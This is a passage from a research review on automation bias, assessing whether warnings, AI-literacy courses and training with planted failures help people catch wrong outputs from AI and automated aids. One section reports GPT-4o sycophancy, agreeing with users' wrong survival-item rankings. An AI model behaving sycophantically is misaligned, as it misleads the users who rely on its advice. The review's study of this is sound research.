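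The logic questions produced the most attractive result in the table, with participants rejecting more wrong advice and accepting more good advice, but there were only two such questions. The increase in good advice accepted could be due to chance, and the improvement in the combined ratio was only just significant (p = 0.04). That improvement was also one of 36 comparisons that Bo and colleagues made between their three interventions and the control group. About two of 36 would be expected to fall below 0.05 even if none of the interventions had any effect.

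Suspicion did little harm in the tissue experiments because most of the samples with correct labels were easy, with one colour ahead by 70% to 30% or more. A suspicious person who checks such a label sees at once that it is right. At work, correct outputs are often hard to confirm, and a doubtful reviewer may reject them. A warning can also be given about a tool that doesn't deserve it. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

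### From doubt to a better decision

For a warning to work, the reader has to doubt the output, check it, recognise what is wrong and act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on chatbots that advise people on behalf of an organisation, separates scepticism, verification and reliance for this reason. Few studies have measured scepticism or verification directly, and data on these chatbots are rare. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), the review found that warnings had weak and mixed effects.

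Lack of doubt does not seem to be the main obstacle. At the end of the first tissue experiment, the students who had received no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and their estimate was the closest of the three groups, yet they had followed more wrong labels than either of the others. In the third experiment, 81% of unwarned participants with AI support said that they had noticed errors, compared with 85% of the warned group. Participants mostly learned from the warning what they would soon have noticed anyway, and knowing how often the AI is wrong doesn't show which labels are wrong.

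Kupfer and colleagues measured checking directly. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that scored the applicants' suitability. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. One group read that errors might occur and that "it is essential to verify the dashboard's assessment by checking all relevant information". Another read that data protection law obliged them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

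The warning about errors increased checking. For the first job, warned participants opened an average of 15 pages of detail about the applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. But the two groups' choices did not differ significantly for either job. Warned participants picked 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. The message about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on choices.

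Where people checked may be part of the reason. They could find the dashboard's errors only on the pages about an applicant's background. For the second job, the only significant increases in checking were in the chatbot transcripts, where there were no errors to find. An instruction to check everything doesn't show people which pages matter. Telling them that the dashboard misreads academic titles would have directed them to the background pages.

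However, the experiment wasn't well suited to finding an improvement. The control group already picked more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room to improve. The score also combines applicants the dashboard had rated correctly with those it hadn't, so it doesn't show how often participants caught the dashboard's errors or overrode its correct ratings. Kupfer and colleagues also excluded four people who had worked unusually fast, and these may have been the ones who accepted the dashboard's scores without checking.

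Warned participants rated the quality of their decisions at 4.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 in the control group, although both groups chose equally well. This is concerning because the extra checking apparently made people more confident without making them more accurate. The disclaimer on the logic questions had a better effect on confidence. People who saw it gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following good advice. No other group showed this difference.

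An error may affect people without changing their judgement. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) measured how much visual information people could take in while they looked at shapes with correct or wrong labels. It did not test a warning. People could take in less when the labels were wrong, but there was no sign that this effect helped them judge the labels afterwards.

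### Visible and invisible errors

Chance can account for part of the disagreement between these experiments, as the two versions of the tissue study show. Differences in the comparison groups account for another part. In the second tissue experiment, unwarned participants read only that AI helps to reduce human error, which is closer to promoting the AI than to saying nothing about it. Peters and Scharlau told both groups that the AI could make errors, so they compared a strong caution with a mild one. They also told the strongly cautioned group that errors could be obvious, which might have reassured people whenever nothing looked odd.

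Another possible explanation is that a warning helps only when reviewers could spot the error without the AI and just need a reason to look. The experiments allow a rough test of this because they show how well people did alone.

| Task | Correct answers without AI | Catch rate without a warning | Change in catch rate with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, third experiment | 96% | 65% | +3 points |
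| Shapes and real or fake pictures | 67% | 54% | +2 points |
| Law-school logic questions | 36% | 44% | +12 points |

(The first two rows give unaided accuracy on the cases that the AI got wrong, the second row for the same people in their first session. The last row gives it for all the logic questions.)

The results don't fit a simple reading of the idea that warnings work when people can see the errors. The errors in the tissue samples were the easiest to see, but the warning had almost no effect on them in the third experiment. The disclaimer did work on the logic questions, which were so hard that people did little better than guessing among five options. People sorted geometric shapes better after the cautious instruction in the laboratory, but worse after it online. Visibility cannot explain that difference, because the shapes and the written instructions were the same.

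The logic questions are a weaker counterexample than they seem. Participants were counted as correctly relying on themselves even when they kept one wrong answer instead of switching to the AI's different wrong answer. The disclaimer made people more willing to reject bad advice, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate than the control group's. They could tell, or guess, that something was wrong with the advice without being able to solve the question. The advice also came with an explanation they could find fault with, unlike a bare label above a tissue sample.

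Visibility limits how many right decisions a warning can produce, but it doesn't determine how many the warning will produce. In the third tissue experiment, wrong labels lowered people's accuracy from 96% to 65%, and the warning recovered 3 of those 31 points. For the shapes and pictures, the instruction recovered 2 of the 13 points lost. If people in the second tissue experiment would also have scored 96% alone, the warning there recovered about half of what they had lost.

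The spread of results in the tissue experiments suggests who benefits from warnings. In the third experiment, unwarned participants followed 35% of the wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of 39 points. If everyone had had the same 35% chance of following each wrong label, the standard deviation would have been about 15 points. If 35% of the people had followed all ten wrong labels and the rest none, it would have been about 48. The actual figure is much closer to the second. Most people seem to have looked at the cells, while a minority went by the label. When errors are visible, then, a warning is useful mainly to people who have stopped looking.

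Other errors leave no sign in the case file. Suppose that a tool predicts health spending as a proxy for health need and rates a patient too low because she has seldom been able to see a doctor. Even to a reviewer who reads every line, her file may look like that of a healthy person with low costs. A general warning can then only make reviewers more willing to override the tool's ratings on such files, including those of people who really are healthy. The reviewer lacks a fact about the tool that the file does not contain. This argument comes from theory, since none of these experiments used errors of this kind.

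No experiment here deliberately varied how visible the AI's errors were, either. A proper test would give the same warning to people who face easy and hard cases, with wrong and correct advice on both, and would include a group that works without advice. If the ceiling account is right, the warning should raise accuracy on the easy cases while adding few wrong overrides. On the hard cases, it should increase wrong overrides nearly as much as it increases caught errors.

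### Repetition, timing and effort

The disclaimer in the experiment by Bo and colleagues appeared beneath every piece of advice, whereas the other messages appeared once, before the first case. Peters and Scharlau suspect that this difference matters. They cite an earlier study in which a disclaimer stayed in view throughout and students relied less on wrong guidance from a language model, and another in which a single disclaimer before a conversation with a chatbot did not change people's attitudes to its answers.

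But constantly displayed warnings have been tested only over short periods. Bo and colleagues asked four questions, and the typical participant finished in under ten minutes. They warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the same worry about the standard disclaimers on many kinds of AI response. A radiologist would see the same warning thousands of times a year, and the software would be right nearly every time. Warnings that appear only on suspect outputs might stay effective for longer, although users in *Safety Nudges* (2026) carried on without explicitly responding to most of them.

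The effect of a message read once can also fade, sometimes within 15 minutes. In the first tissue experiment, students who were not told the error rate followed more wrong labels as the task went on, while those who had read that it was 20% stayed at about the same level, so the message seems to have protected them against growing complacency. In the third experiment, however, both the warned and unwarned groups with AI support followed more wrong labels in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first.

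Participants in the image study also saw failures for themselves when the advice deteriorated. Trust ratings fell and distrust rose in both groups, though only after the advice had dropped well below 75% accuracy. During that phase, d′ for sorting the images was 1.4 in the cautioned group and 1.3 in the other, too close to tell apart. Once the advice improved, people used it as effectively as before, even though their trust had not recovered. People's feelings about a tool are evidently easier to change than their use of it. Other experiments test practice on a failing tool, which is a separate kind of training.

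A disclaimer has the advantage of requiring little effort, since reading it took people hardly any extra time. Bo and colleagues also tested advice that left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. On the jar estimates, this nearly doubled the time participants spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. As a result, they followed less of the bad advice, but by some measures they also followed less of the good advice.

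Acting on a warning takes far more time than reading it. If a tool is wrong on 5% of cases, a reviewer has to check 20 outputs on average to find one error. A radiologist who examined every image as thoroughly as before would have to do much of the work that AI support saved in the Swedish screening trial. Participants in these experiments had no such pressure to skip checks, apart from a ten-minute limit per job in the hiring task. Kupfer and colleagues expect warnings to make more difference in real workplaces, because heavy workloads make automation bias more common and so there is more of it to reduce. The attention-based explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* suggests they would make less difference, because a warning does not reduce a reviewer's workload.

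## General courses on how AI works and fails

A warning can make reviewers more doubtful, but it gives them little idea which outputs to doubt. A course is long enough to explain why AI makes mistakes. For example, people who know that a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text may stop mistaking a fluent answer for a correct one. Educators call this kind of knowledge AI literacy. If it helped reviewers tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, employers could teach it once for all their tools instead of finding out where each one fails.

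Surveys give some reason to hope that general courses help. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study of clinicians by Jacobs and colleagues. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But clinicians who know about machine learning probably differ in other ways, and agreeing with the AI is only a mistake when the AI is wrong. Researchers have to assign people to a course at random to measure its effect.

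### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru compared two short lessons on ChatGPT with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Seventeen read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths, which took about a minute. The other 19 read the same introduction and then learned how ChatGPT predicts text, what its limitations and risks are, and how to write good prompts. They also saw screenshots of real mistakes. This took 4.3 minutes on average.

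The students immediately started eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. Students who declined to use ChatGPT's answer chose from four others.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and course text |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 44% | 51% |
| Wrong-override rate | 19% | 37% |
| d′ for spotting wrong solutions | 0.7 | 0.4 |

(The d′ values are again rough.)

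Overall, the students adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The difference in catch rates could easily be due to chance, but the rise of 18 percentage points in the wrong-override rate was significant (p = 0.025). That rise was also three times the largest one in the six comparisons of short warnings.

Students who rejected a correct answer always lost a point, because the other options were all wrong. They rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times, not much better than guessing among four options. If both groups were equally good at solving the puzzles themselves, the course text lowered the average student's score by about 0.6 points out of eight.

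If the tool were wrong in only 10% of cases, the same changes in the two rates would mean about 22 extra wrong overrides for every extra error caught.

The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. A rough 95% interval for the change in the catch rate runs from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 27, so the paper's title is more definite than its data justify. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the course text. This removed the least patient readers from one group only, which should have made the text look more effective.

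Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because students would then have rejected more wrong answers too. But the share of wrong answers they rejected did rise slightly, and with so few students, the results are compatible with a greater readiness to reject any answer. The decision times also fit this explanation. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones, and those who had read the course text were no slower than the others.

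Students' responses to one puzzle suggest why facts about language models may not have helped. ChatGPT's solution gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 students adopted its answer. They could have seen that something was wrong by reading the solution closely, even without knowing how ChatGPT works, but apparently many did not read it that closely.

Other short texts have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied less on wrong outputs after reading that AI performs worse on data unlike what it has seen before. That text described a condition under which AI errs, so it was a step towards failure-specific training. Chiang and Yin returned to the subject in *Exploring the Effects of Machine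 Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022).

The AI used may explain the difference as much as the texts do. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. They recommend that future courses also describe the tasks on which a language model is reliable. The Estonian students read about ChatGPT's strengths with language, but this was little help in deciding whether to trust it with a maths puzzle.

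### A two-hour workshop

A longer course that included practice had more encouraging results, though on a different kind of task. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school, of whom 76 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not.

The workshop began with how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. The pupils then discussed common problems in chatbot answers. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and then improved the prompt or asked another question. None of these exercises used the science problems from the later test.

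Two days later, both groups had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out something important and were likely to produce a poor answer.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
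| Average final score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The pupils from the workshop accepted fewer incomplete prompts and asked far more follow-up questions. They also distinguished more sharply between answers to complete and incomplete prompts when they judged whether the chatbot was right. To protect the pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, so they could not compare each judgement with the actual answer. Instead, they used the type of prompt as a guide to the answer's quality, after checking that incomplete prompts tended to produce poor answers. This means we can't calculate a catch rate or a wrong-override rate from the results.

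The study reports d′, but for telling complete prompts from incomplete ones. It was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

The gain in final scores was small and uncertain. Clerc and colleagues found a significant difference with a rank-based test (p = 0.04), but a rough 95% interval for the difference in averages runs from −0.2 to 2.4 points. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats pupils in the same class as independent.

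Which classes attended the workshop also depended on the timetable, so the two groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and Clerc and colleagues excluded 19 pupils who did not finish all six problems. If weaker pupils were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, that alone could have changed the averages.

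The study cannot separate the effects of the facts and the practice, because the pupils in the workshop had both and the others had neither. The results suggest that the practice mattered more, because follow-up questions, which the pupils had rehearsed, became twice as common, while the pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI hardly changed.

Clerc and colleagues suggest that practice in the workshop may also have helped pupils act usefully on the problems they noticed. Pupils who had not taken the workshop scored about 4 points lower on average when they replaced a complete prompt than when they accepted it, while the workshop group showed no such loss. Asking follow-up questions after incomplete prompts was associated with better final answers only in the workshop group.

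That skill may not carry over to other decision aids. A pupil who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another question, but a radiologist or welfare officer often sees only a fixed score or category. To check it, they have to look for evidence elsewhere, and a course on prompting gives them no practice in that.

### A lesson on sycophancy

Prompting courses can also focus on one weakness of language models. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested a lesson on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when those users are wrong. The 60 participants, adults with little experience of chatbots, ranked items in imaginary survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with the language model GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking.

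After two such tasks, everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. They then watched one of two further videos, assigned at random. One gave 28 people general advice on writing clear prompts. The other taught 32 people to watch for undue agreement, keep their own assumptions out of prompts, and ask for criticism and evidence. Both groups then completed two more tasks.

People's final rankings were no more accurate after the lesson on sycophancy than after the general advice. GPT-4o also repeated users' wrong items about as often after either video. After the sycophancy video, it became less likely to put those items in exactly the same positions as the user had (odds ratio 0.26). Koyuturk and colleagues describe this as better advice, although the items were still wrong in their new positions. On a related measure, GPT-4o's rankings started out closer to users' own in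 the sycophancy group, so part of the later drop may be a return to normal.

This experiment only partly compares general with failure-specific training, because both groups had heard about sycophancy and the general advice was about clear prompts, not scepticism. Participants also contributed to the errors they were supposed to catch, since the model tended to recommend more wrong items when their first ranking contained more of them. Reviewers who receive a finished score from a decision aid don't influence its errors in this way.

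### Feeling better informed

Courses seem to change what people think they know more easily than how they decide. The Estonian students who read the course text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they then rejected more of its correct answers. They did not feel significantly better informed about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew about them.

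A more active exercise also raised people's opinion of their own knowledge of AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training. They then rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. The difference is fairly large, but the experiment tested how well people resist persuasion by AI, so it doesn't show whether the exercise helps people catch more wrong outputs.

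Clerc and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between pupils' answers to the questionnaire about AI and their scores on the science problems. The questionnaire was not validated for this age group, so it may have been a poor measure. Still, an employer who asked staff whether a course had left them better informed would have counted the Estonian text as a success.

### Testing trained doctors and testing training

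Several trials with physicians involve much longer courses, and their results are easy to misread. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

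| | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who had taken the course | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Physicians who had not taken the course | Not tested | Not tested |

(The figures are average scores for diagnostic reasoning.)

After adjustment, the physicians given flawed advice scored 14 points lower. The course clearly didn't make it safe to give them wrong advice, but the trial cannot show how much it helped. Without the course, physicians might have lost 28 points, which would mean it halved the loss, or the same 14, which would mean it made no difference. The trial randomly assigned only the advice, and its registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*, states that all the physicians were to complete the course before taking part.

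The size of the loss is also hard to interpret because the study had no group without advice. Physicians may have done worse because the wrong recommendations misled them, or because they lacked the correct recommendations that helped the other group.

In a related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, access to a language model raised scores by 27.5 points after adjustment. Losing a benefit of that size on three of six cases would lower the average score by about 14 points, even if the wrong advice did no harm. This comparison is rough because the cases and conditions may have differed. The 2025 trial suggests that trained physicians remain susceptible to wrong advice, but it doesn't isolate the harm done by following it.

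All 58 physicians in the related trial had received AI training. Those with access to the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who used conventional resources. The abstract concludes that there is a "critical need for AI education", but untrained physicians might have gained just as much from access. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so the course had not taught them to make full use of its abilities.

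Physicians without AI scored 43% in Pakistan but 74% in the trial described by Sánchez, in which access to GPT-4 hardly helped physicians. The two trials evidently differed in much more than training, so comparing their results does not isolate its effect.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a way to help physicians who already have training. The 72 physicians assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

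According to DecenTrialz's page on the trial, physicians had to complete at least ten hours of structured training, including hands-on practice, to enter. The course had therefore left room for improvement, but the trial again had no untrained group. The result also doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure or the rating for each case helped more. Physicians could see which recommendations to doubt only from the rating, and failure-specific training has a similar aim.

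A hospital could test a course by randomly assigning physicians to take it now or in three months, so that all of them still get the training. Before the second group starts, both groups would assess the same mix of correct and wrong recommendations. The hospital could then measure the course's effect by comparing how often each group caught wrong recommendations and how often it overrode correct ones.

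### Reading, practice and lasting effects

None of these studies randomly assigned people to read about AI's failures or practise dealing with them. The French workshop looks better than the Estonian text, but it was about 28 times as long, the pupils were younger, the task was different and the groups were not random. Morrill and Noetel's result shows that reading can sometimes be enough. The physicians in the 2026 trial had practised and still did better with additional cues.

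There is still a good argument for practice. People can learn from reading that they should question an answer, but checking is a skill they need to use at the right moment. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants did some of their extra checking where there were no errors. Practice with feedback could correct that. It need not involve planting failures in the tool that people will later use, which is a separate training method with its own experiments.

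A fair comparison would give two groups the same facts and the same amount of time. One group would spend the second hour reading examples, while the other would judge answers and find out which were wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, but it leaves open which approach works better because every student had both a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and a session with a chatbot.

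The evidence on how long the effects last is weaker still. Puppart and Aru tested their students immediately after the reading, and Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days. Neither study tested people a second time, so even the two-day results don't show whether the effect had begun to fade. I found no study that tracked how a general course affected reviewers' decisions over weeks or months.

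Two days without using a tool are also very different from two months of daily use. A reviewer whose software is nearly always right may grow complacent, as some people seemed to do even during Vicente and Matute's short first tissue experiment. The effects of training might fade in the same way, or daily work might give reviewers enough practice to maintain them. Without a later test, employers have no good basis for deciding whether staff need a refresher after a month, a year or not at all.

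## Practising with a tool that fails

A trainer can also have trainees work with a decision aid that makes planted errors, and then tell them which errors they missed. The trainees don't know when the aid will fail. They find out for themselves what happens when they don't check, which should change their habits more than hearing that errors are possible. Most research on this method predates language models and used simulated industrial equipment, usually with engineering students as the operators.

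### Missed alarms on a spacecraft

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared planted failures with a warning alone. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within their target ranges until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A decision aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps to deal with it. The operator carries out the steps and orders a repair, which takes a minute and works only if the diagnosis is right.

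Operators can check both the alarm and the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past four minutes. But each reading appears only after a mouse click and disappears after ten seconds. Operators also have to record one value every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears, so checking competes with other work.

On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid missed two of the ten practice faults for about half of the students and detected all ten for the rest. The students whose aid missed faults wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute block the experimenter told them how well they had done. The aid gave no wrong diagnoses to either group during practice.

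The test was held the same day, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
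| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice made a large difference to the first missed alarm. Bahner and colleagues do not give the counts behind these percentages, but the percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, which would leave out two of the 23. With those counts, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 19 to 81 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be modest or very large.

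Practice with missed alarms did not measurably help students reject the aid's wrong diagnosis. By then, both groups had also met two missed alarms in the test, the second just one fault earlier, but most students still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Those who accepted it had checked less on the first nine faults, opening 49% of the readings relevant to diagnosis, compared with 89% for those who rejected it. But about a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

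The study does not report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis or declared a fault that didn't exist, so we can't calculate a wrong-override rate or d′. The extra checking may have come with some needless interventions.

### Wrong diagnoses

An earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, used the opposite failure in training. The aid detected every fault but sometimes named the wrong one. Trainees who had seen these wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that failures might occur. They did not check the system more often while the alarm was silent.

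Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also reported in 2008 that wrong diagnoses in training increased checking. The two publications have the same three authors and the same kind of training, so they may describe one experiment and should not count as two confirmations. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that 21% of the participants in the 2008 study followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is five of the 24 participants, too few to show whether the training prevented errors as well as increasing checking.

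A larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), measured errors directly. It studied 88 engineering students who had learned to find faults by hand and passed a 45-minute test of that skill. They practised briefly with an aid that made no mistakes, but the researchers told them all that it was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid then misdiagnosed the first fault of the actual session, diagnosed the next 5 or 20 correctly, and made another mistake at the end. For the other half, it diagnosed 5 or 20 faults correctly before making its first mistake at the end.

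| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing a single wrong diagnosis seems to have raised the catch rate from 80% to 95%. The published test gives p < 0.03, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.05. Nearly all the benefit was in the groups that saw the second failure soon after the first, and after 20 correct diagnoses the groups differed by one person.

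Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that the early failure had a lasting effect on behaviour. Students who had experienced it opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout the two-hour session, compared with 92% for those who hadn't. They took no longer to decide. The difference in checking lasted, but the experiment doesn't show that the extra checking was still preventing errors by the end.

The students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, while they went on checking almost everything. Trust also did not match behaviour in the image experiment by Peters and Scharlau, so ratings of trust are a poor measure of whether planted errors have worked.

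Both of these experiments tested participants within hours of the failure. Another, published in 2016, held its test a week later. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated industrial process. One group's aid never failed, another's missed faults, and a third's detected faults but misdiagnosed them. In the three-hour test, everyone encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

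This design tests training content more fairly than the others because all three groups practised for the same time and only the failures differed. Its results agree with those of the spacecraft study. Practice seems to protect people against the kind of failure they have met, and practising with missed alarms does not prepare them for wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function of a tool. This matters to reviewers who receive both alerts and recommendations. For example, a radiologist who has learned that the software can miss a tumour may still accept its wrong description of one it found.

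The training in these studies was only partly failure-specific. Students learned which function could fail, but not which faults it might fail on. They could check that function more often across all cases, which is useful when a check takes a few clicks but adds a lot of work when it takes as long as the original task.

### Looking without noticing

Checking does not always reveal an error. The 2012 article by Manzey and colleagues gives a fuller account of the experiment with 88 students and adds another with 56 others. In the added experiment, 18 people followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, even though 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings. The other seven had left out at least one.

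People who caught the error slowed down when a reading contradicted the diagnosis. Those who missed it looked at the readings for no longer than usual, apparently still checking them but not taking in what they saw.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation after the final diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped a necessary reading, and five had opened all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of the four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the flow had been much too low. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could recall all the necessary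 readings they had checked.

The numbers are tiny, but they show a weakness in judging training by how many pages or readings people open. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, warned participants also opened more pages without choosing better applicants. A trainer could ask people to write down what a reading shows before they accept the diagnosis, and give feedback on that answer as well as on the decision, though none of these experiments tried this.

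### What the first live failure teaches

Reichenbach and colleagues use two feedback loops to explain the effects of experience. Each correct output increases trust, so people check less carefully. If nothing bad happens, they have even less reason to check next time. A failure interrupts this process, and a single failure can outweigh many successes. The loops may explain why Manzey and Parasuraman concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice", since more hours with a tool that works would only strengthen the first loop.

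A real failure at work can also start the second loop. In the spacecraft study, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice the first missed alarm, but only 22% failed to notice the second. The second fault was probably not much easier to notice, since the students who had practised did equally well on both. The warned-only group seems to have learned about as much from one live failure as the others had from two planted ones.

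The training therefore helped mainly by preparing people for the first live failure. In a chemical plant, that could prevent an accident. When a first failure does little harm and is obvious, the training may not help much.

Reviewers learn from a tool's failure during use only if they find out about it. In the simulator, an undetected fault soon pushed the oxygen or pressure out of range, so the students discovered their mistake within minutes. A radiologist who accepts a tool's false reassurance may not hear of the missed cancer for years, if ever. Until then, the error looks like another correct output and gives the radiologist one more reason to stop checking. Trainers who plant an error know the right answer, so they can reveal it immediately. This is the best argument for planting errors in jobs with slow feedback, although the simulator studies cannot test it because their feedback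 was so fast.

It is also unclear how long either lesson lasts. The two missed alarms in the spacecraft test were only three faults apart, or roughly 20 minutes if the faults were evenly spaced. Manzey and colleagues point out that people normally develop habits with automation over months or years, while experimenters have to compress that process into a few hours.

The results also vary widely between experiments, even though all of them used versions of the same simulator. The share of untrained people who followed a first wrong diagnosis was 20% in one study and up to half in another, while in the spacecraft study about 74% of participants across both groups did so. Something other than practice with failures must have a large effect, perhaps skill at diagnosing faults by hand or the difficulty of the particular fault. The spacecraft study also had only 23 participants, so it could have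 missed a large effect of practice. Even if both groups had followed the wrong diagnosis at the same rate, a rough 95% interval for that effect would extend about 36 percentage points in either direction.

### Whether distrust spreads

It may be an advantage that learned distrust stays with the function that failed. If an aid's alarms are unreliable but its diagnoses are excellent, people should check for missed faults and keep using the diagnoses. Researchers who study trust in automation use the term "functional specificity" for this ability to distinguish between parts of a system, and Bahner and colleagues regard it as desirable. But they also cite an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), again in simulated process control, in which distrust spread from one function to another.

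A much larger experiment also found spreading. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to play a farmer who predicts how much water two invented crops need, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. Participants got a useful rule for one crop but had to work out the relationship themselves for the other, which was harder.

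Participants first studied 20 past predictions by an AI, including its errors. They then made ten practice predictions for each of two crops and saw after each one how they and the AI had done. The AI made the best possible predictions for both crops in some groups and large mistakes on one crop in others. For ten further rounds, participants decided whether to use their own prediction or delegate it to the AI, whose answer they could not see.

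When the AI was bad at the hard crop, people also delegated fewer predictions for the easy one. The share fell from 46% to 35% in one version of the experiment and from 52% to 41% in another. The versions differed in whether the unpredictable part of the crops' needs came as small, constant variation or rare, large jumps. The AI was still as good as possible at the easy crop, with an average error of about 3 units, compared with 8 or 9 for people's own predictions. People who distrusted it there therefore usually lost money.

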